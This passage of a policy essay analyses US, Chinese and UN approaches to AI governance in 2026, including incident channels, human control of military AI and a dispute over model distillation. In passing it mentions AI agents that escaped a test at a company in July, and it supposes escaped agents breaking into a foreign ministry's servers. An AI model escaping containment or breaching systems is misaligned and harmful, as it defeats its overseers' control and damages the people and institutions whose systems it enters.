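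The innovation argument also fits poorly with the administration's own conduct. The administration held up the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Pentagon had earlier designated the company a supply-chain risk, Roytburg reported. On Truth Social, Trump boasted of his government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. The administration is already regulating these companies, but it does so case by case, and officials can change their minds. At a Brookings meeting in July, experts said that many countries in Pax Silica wanted assurances about access to American models after the government's hold on Fable 5. Published rules might have worried these countries less.

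The fear that China would cheat is harder to answer. Türk asked the two countries to align their rules, but they have not announced any way to check each other's compliance.

Trump is hostile to global governance, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) judged that the United States did not seem ready to leave the UN entirely. While it remains a member, it can veto binding rules in the Security Council, and a later president could help write such rules without first having to rejoin.

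### Opposition at home and the new Congress

Some of Trump's critics run the companies he says he is protecting. The day after his speech, Altman asked the Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting, and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Amodei again proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Roytburg (2026), who gives this account in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also pointed out that a few well-funded companies could meet such demands most easily.

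Groups with no AI models to sell also objected to Trump's approach. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate on 16 September, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted the government, not the companies, to set safety standards, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Their case was close to Türk's, but they cited public safety and national security rather than human rights law, which would probably be more persuasive to American senators.

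In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules. That fairly describes the General Assembly that week, but it leaves out the 34 countries that had signed the American statement in June. Nvidia's Huang and other executives also agree with Trump that the fears are overblown.

The November midterm elections may change American law more than American diplomacy. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale predicted that AI would top the new Congress's agenda and that lawmakers would hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Congress can do both without the president's approval. A committee could demand OpenAI's internal records on the July attack and question its managers under oath, powers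 that the investigators who spent six days at the company lacked.

New laws will be harder to pass. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses. The same analysis found that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so members of Congress may not feel elected to regulate it. But AI safety campaign groups did well and the industry's groups did badly, which should make members less afraid of the industry's money.

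A Democratic Congress could therefore pass some of what Türk asked of host states, perhaps in a compromise that Trump would accept. But it cannot make him negotiate red lines with other countries, because the president conducts those negotiations and the Senate can only approve or reject a treaty that he brings to it.

### China's support for the UN

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Ma (2025) set out this position at the launch of the Global Dialogue, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. The first of his five principles was sovereign equality, meaning that every country has a right to develop AI, share in decisions about it and benefit from it. He wanted developing countries to have a greater voice, and governments to gradually build a global framework and standards that "enjoy broad consensus".

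Ma also urged countries to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept". A day earlier, in the Security Council, he had criticised "high fences around a small yard", the Biden administration's phrase for tight controls on a few sensitive technologies. CSIS interprets this as criticism of American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. China's support for cooperation on AI thus includes a demand that the United States stop withholding technology.

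Chinese officials kept to these themes in September 2026. Defence minister Dong Jun called for cooperation on AI and opposed exclusive blocs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*. A week later Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he encouraged open-source development and wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses. He also asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks.

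Xi himself made only general statements. He called for a consensus-based framework at the BRICS summit, then said at the White House on 24 September that the United States and China had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it "always under human control".

There is a good argument for China's approach. Countries without an AI industry will suffer if AI goes badly wrong. They have almost no say in how companies build it, but nearly all of them have a seat at the UN. If the leading countries wrote the rules alone, the rest could reasonably suspect them of protecting their lead. Pakistan, which is close to China, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reported.

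The approach also serves China's interests. CSIS argues that the Chinese leadership sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence abroad while the United States withdraws. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but it probably means China will press harder for rules that spread technology than for rules that let foreigners inspect its data centres.

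China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Ma expected WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue to reinforce each other.

Speakers at the Brookings meeting described WAICO as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They noted that few African countries had taken part, although WAICO is meant for developing countries. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. Several also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would divide AI governance into two camps.

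### Where China and Türk agree

China agrees with Türk that governments should work through multilateral bodies and that no country can handle AI alone. Fu's request for emergency response and cross-border cooperation could lead to the kind of incident reporting Türk wants. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN framework.

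Shortly before the General Assembly's debate, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg reported that neither China nor the United States joined them. China had not opposed oversight, but it may have disliked a text that Western governments had written, or it may not want binding measures. Its public statements are consistent with either explanation.

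China's emphasis on sovereignty would cause the most trouble for independent verification. Outside experts would need access to Chinese models and perhaps to the data centres that run them. China already regulates AI at home, but its own authorities check compliance. If a UN team asked to test an unreleased DeepSeek model, Chinese officials could refuse on the principle of sovereign equality that Ma put first. American officials would probably refuse a similar request about an OpenAI model, for their own reasons.

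The widest gap is over human rights. Türk's speech of 7 September also criticised China over Xinjiang and Tibet, and the Chinese government regularly treats such criticism as interference in its internal affairs. The human rights due diligence Türk proposed would bring the same dispute into AI policy. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang were using a data system to select people for investigation. A Chinese company selling software for such a system would have to check whether its product helped the police violate people's rights, and act on what it found.

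Ma called for a "people-centered approach" to AI, which he explained as letting all countries share in the benefits and drive their own development. In Türk's framework, human rights also protect individuals from their own government. A Chinese official could agree with nearly everything Türk has said about concentrated corporate power and still reject that protection.

China could in principle cooperate on preventing AI from escaping human control and ignore Türk's other concerns. Türk makes this harder by insisting that governments judge AI's risks mainly by their effect on human rights. He could hardly exempt China, since his job is to defend human rights everywhere.

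It is also unclear how worried China's leaders are about catastrophe. Participants at the Brookings meeting disagreed over whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Some thought that recent American actions and new models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds. Participants did observe that Chinese AI law includes risk categories from the international AI safety reports.

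### The talks between the two governments

While Trump was rejecting global rules in public, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was discussing AI with China. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of the General Assembly, and on 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, so it was the first only under Trump's second administration. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Axios reported that month that the US government had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Center on International Cooperation called it a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

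Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese ministry's servers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by American intelligence and retaliate. An early message from Washington explaining the accident would give them a reason to wait, though they would have to decide whether to believe it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.

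The channel would work well only if companies in both countries noticed incidents quickly and had a duty to report them. No federal law clearly requires a developer to tell the US government about an escape like the one in July. Türk asked host states to create that duty, and meeting his demand would make the administration's agreement with China more useful.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke described Trump's remarks and China's account in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported Bessent's claim about military decisions in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The table lists these points alongside the earlier ones.

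| Date | Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US announcement; China's commerce ministry confirmed a first dialogue |
| November 2026 | The need for some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, with no details |
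| November 2026 | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, but no written statement released after the talks |

An unwritten understanding between two presidents has some value, because each can give orders to his own armed forces. But the officers who follow those orders need to know whether "involved" means that a person approves every target or only that a commander switches the system on. Without an agreed text, each government can choose the meaning that suits it, and the next president may not feel bound by the understanding.

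"Joint guardrails" is even vaguer and could cover a ban on AI-designed pathogens, a shared safety test or further meetings. Trump also rejected global AI regulation that month, but he could still support a deal with China. He objects to international bodies that might constrain the United States, whereas he can negotiate with Xi himself and abandon the deal if China does not keep its side.

Trump has claimed more agreement with China than Xi has confirmed. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi, speaking hours later, did not contradict him, but he talked about managing AI and keeping it under control, which did not sound like leaving it as it was.

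### The quarrel over distillation

The day after Türk's speech, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported the accusation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. A developer might send the stronger model a million programming problems and train a new model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same ability from scratch. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

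The two governments disagree about how serious distillation is. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told the agency that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. All three sources have obvious loyalties, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

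If the US official is right, a slowdown in American development would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have fewer advances to copy. A company that learns by copying can catch up with the leader but needs its own research to get ahead, so Trump's fear that China would overtake a more cautious United States would be less convincing. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers are better able to keep advancing on their own, and his fear is more reasonable.

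The dispute also makes verification harder to negotiate. To compare the dangers of their models, the two countries would have to share information such as how the models perform on hacking tests and how their safeguards work. American officials who believe that Chinese companies are copying on an industrial scale will hesitate to provide it. Chinese officials can easily see the accusations of copying and the export controls on chips, which Xi particularly wanted Trump to relax in September, as one effort to hold their country back.

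A model trained by distillation can learn the original's hacking skills without learning to refuse criminals, unless its developer adds safeguards. Strict rules for American companies would then protect the public less, because some of the same abilities would reappear in models those rules do not cover. This is a practical reason for the alignment Türk asked for, even if the two governments never settle their dispute over copying.

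### How close they are to aligning

By early December the US and Chinese governments were talking regularly about AI, which they had not done a year earlier. None of the points they had announced would require a developer in either country to delay a model, let an outsider test it or tell the public if it escaped.

The American and Chinese approaches were already similar in that both governments had stayed out of the European-led call for binding measures and wanted their own companies to keep advancing. Türk's phrase "align their approaches" could by itself include agreement on weak rules, but his other demands rule that out.

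A more useful agreement would probably begin with risks that threaten both countries. One option is Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, since an epidemic would spread beyond the country where it began. Participants at the Brookings meeting also suggested a joint response to incidents involving models that anyone can download, and the reporting of AI risks that could spread through the financial system. They doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial without such cooperation between the two governments. None of these steps requires the United States to accept a global regulator or China to accept Türk's view of Xinjiang. All of them would still need a written text and a way for each government to check whether the other was complying.
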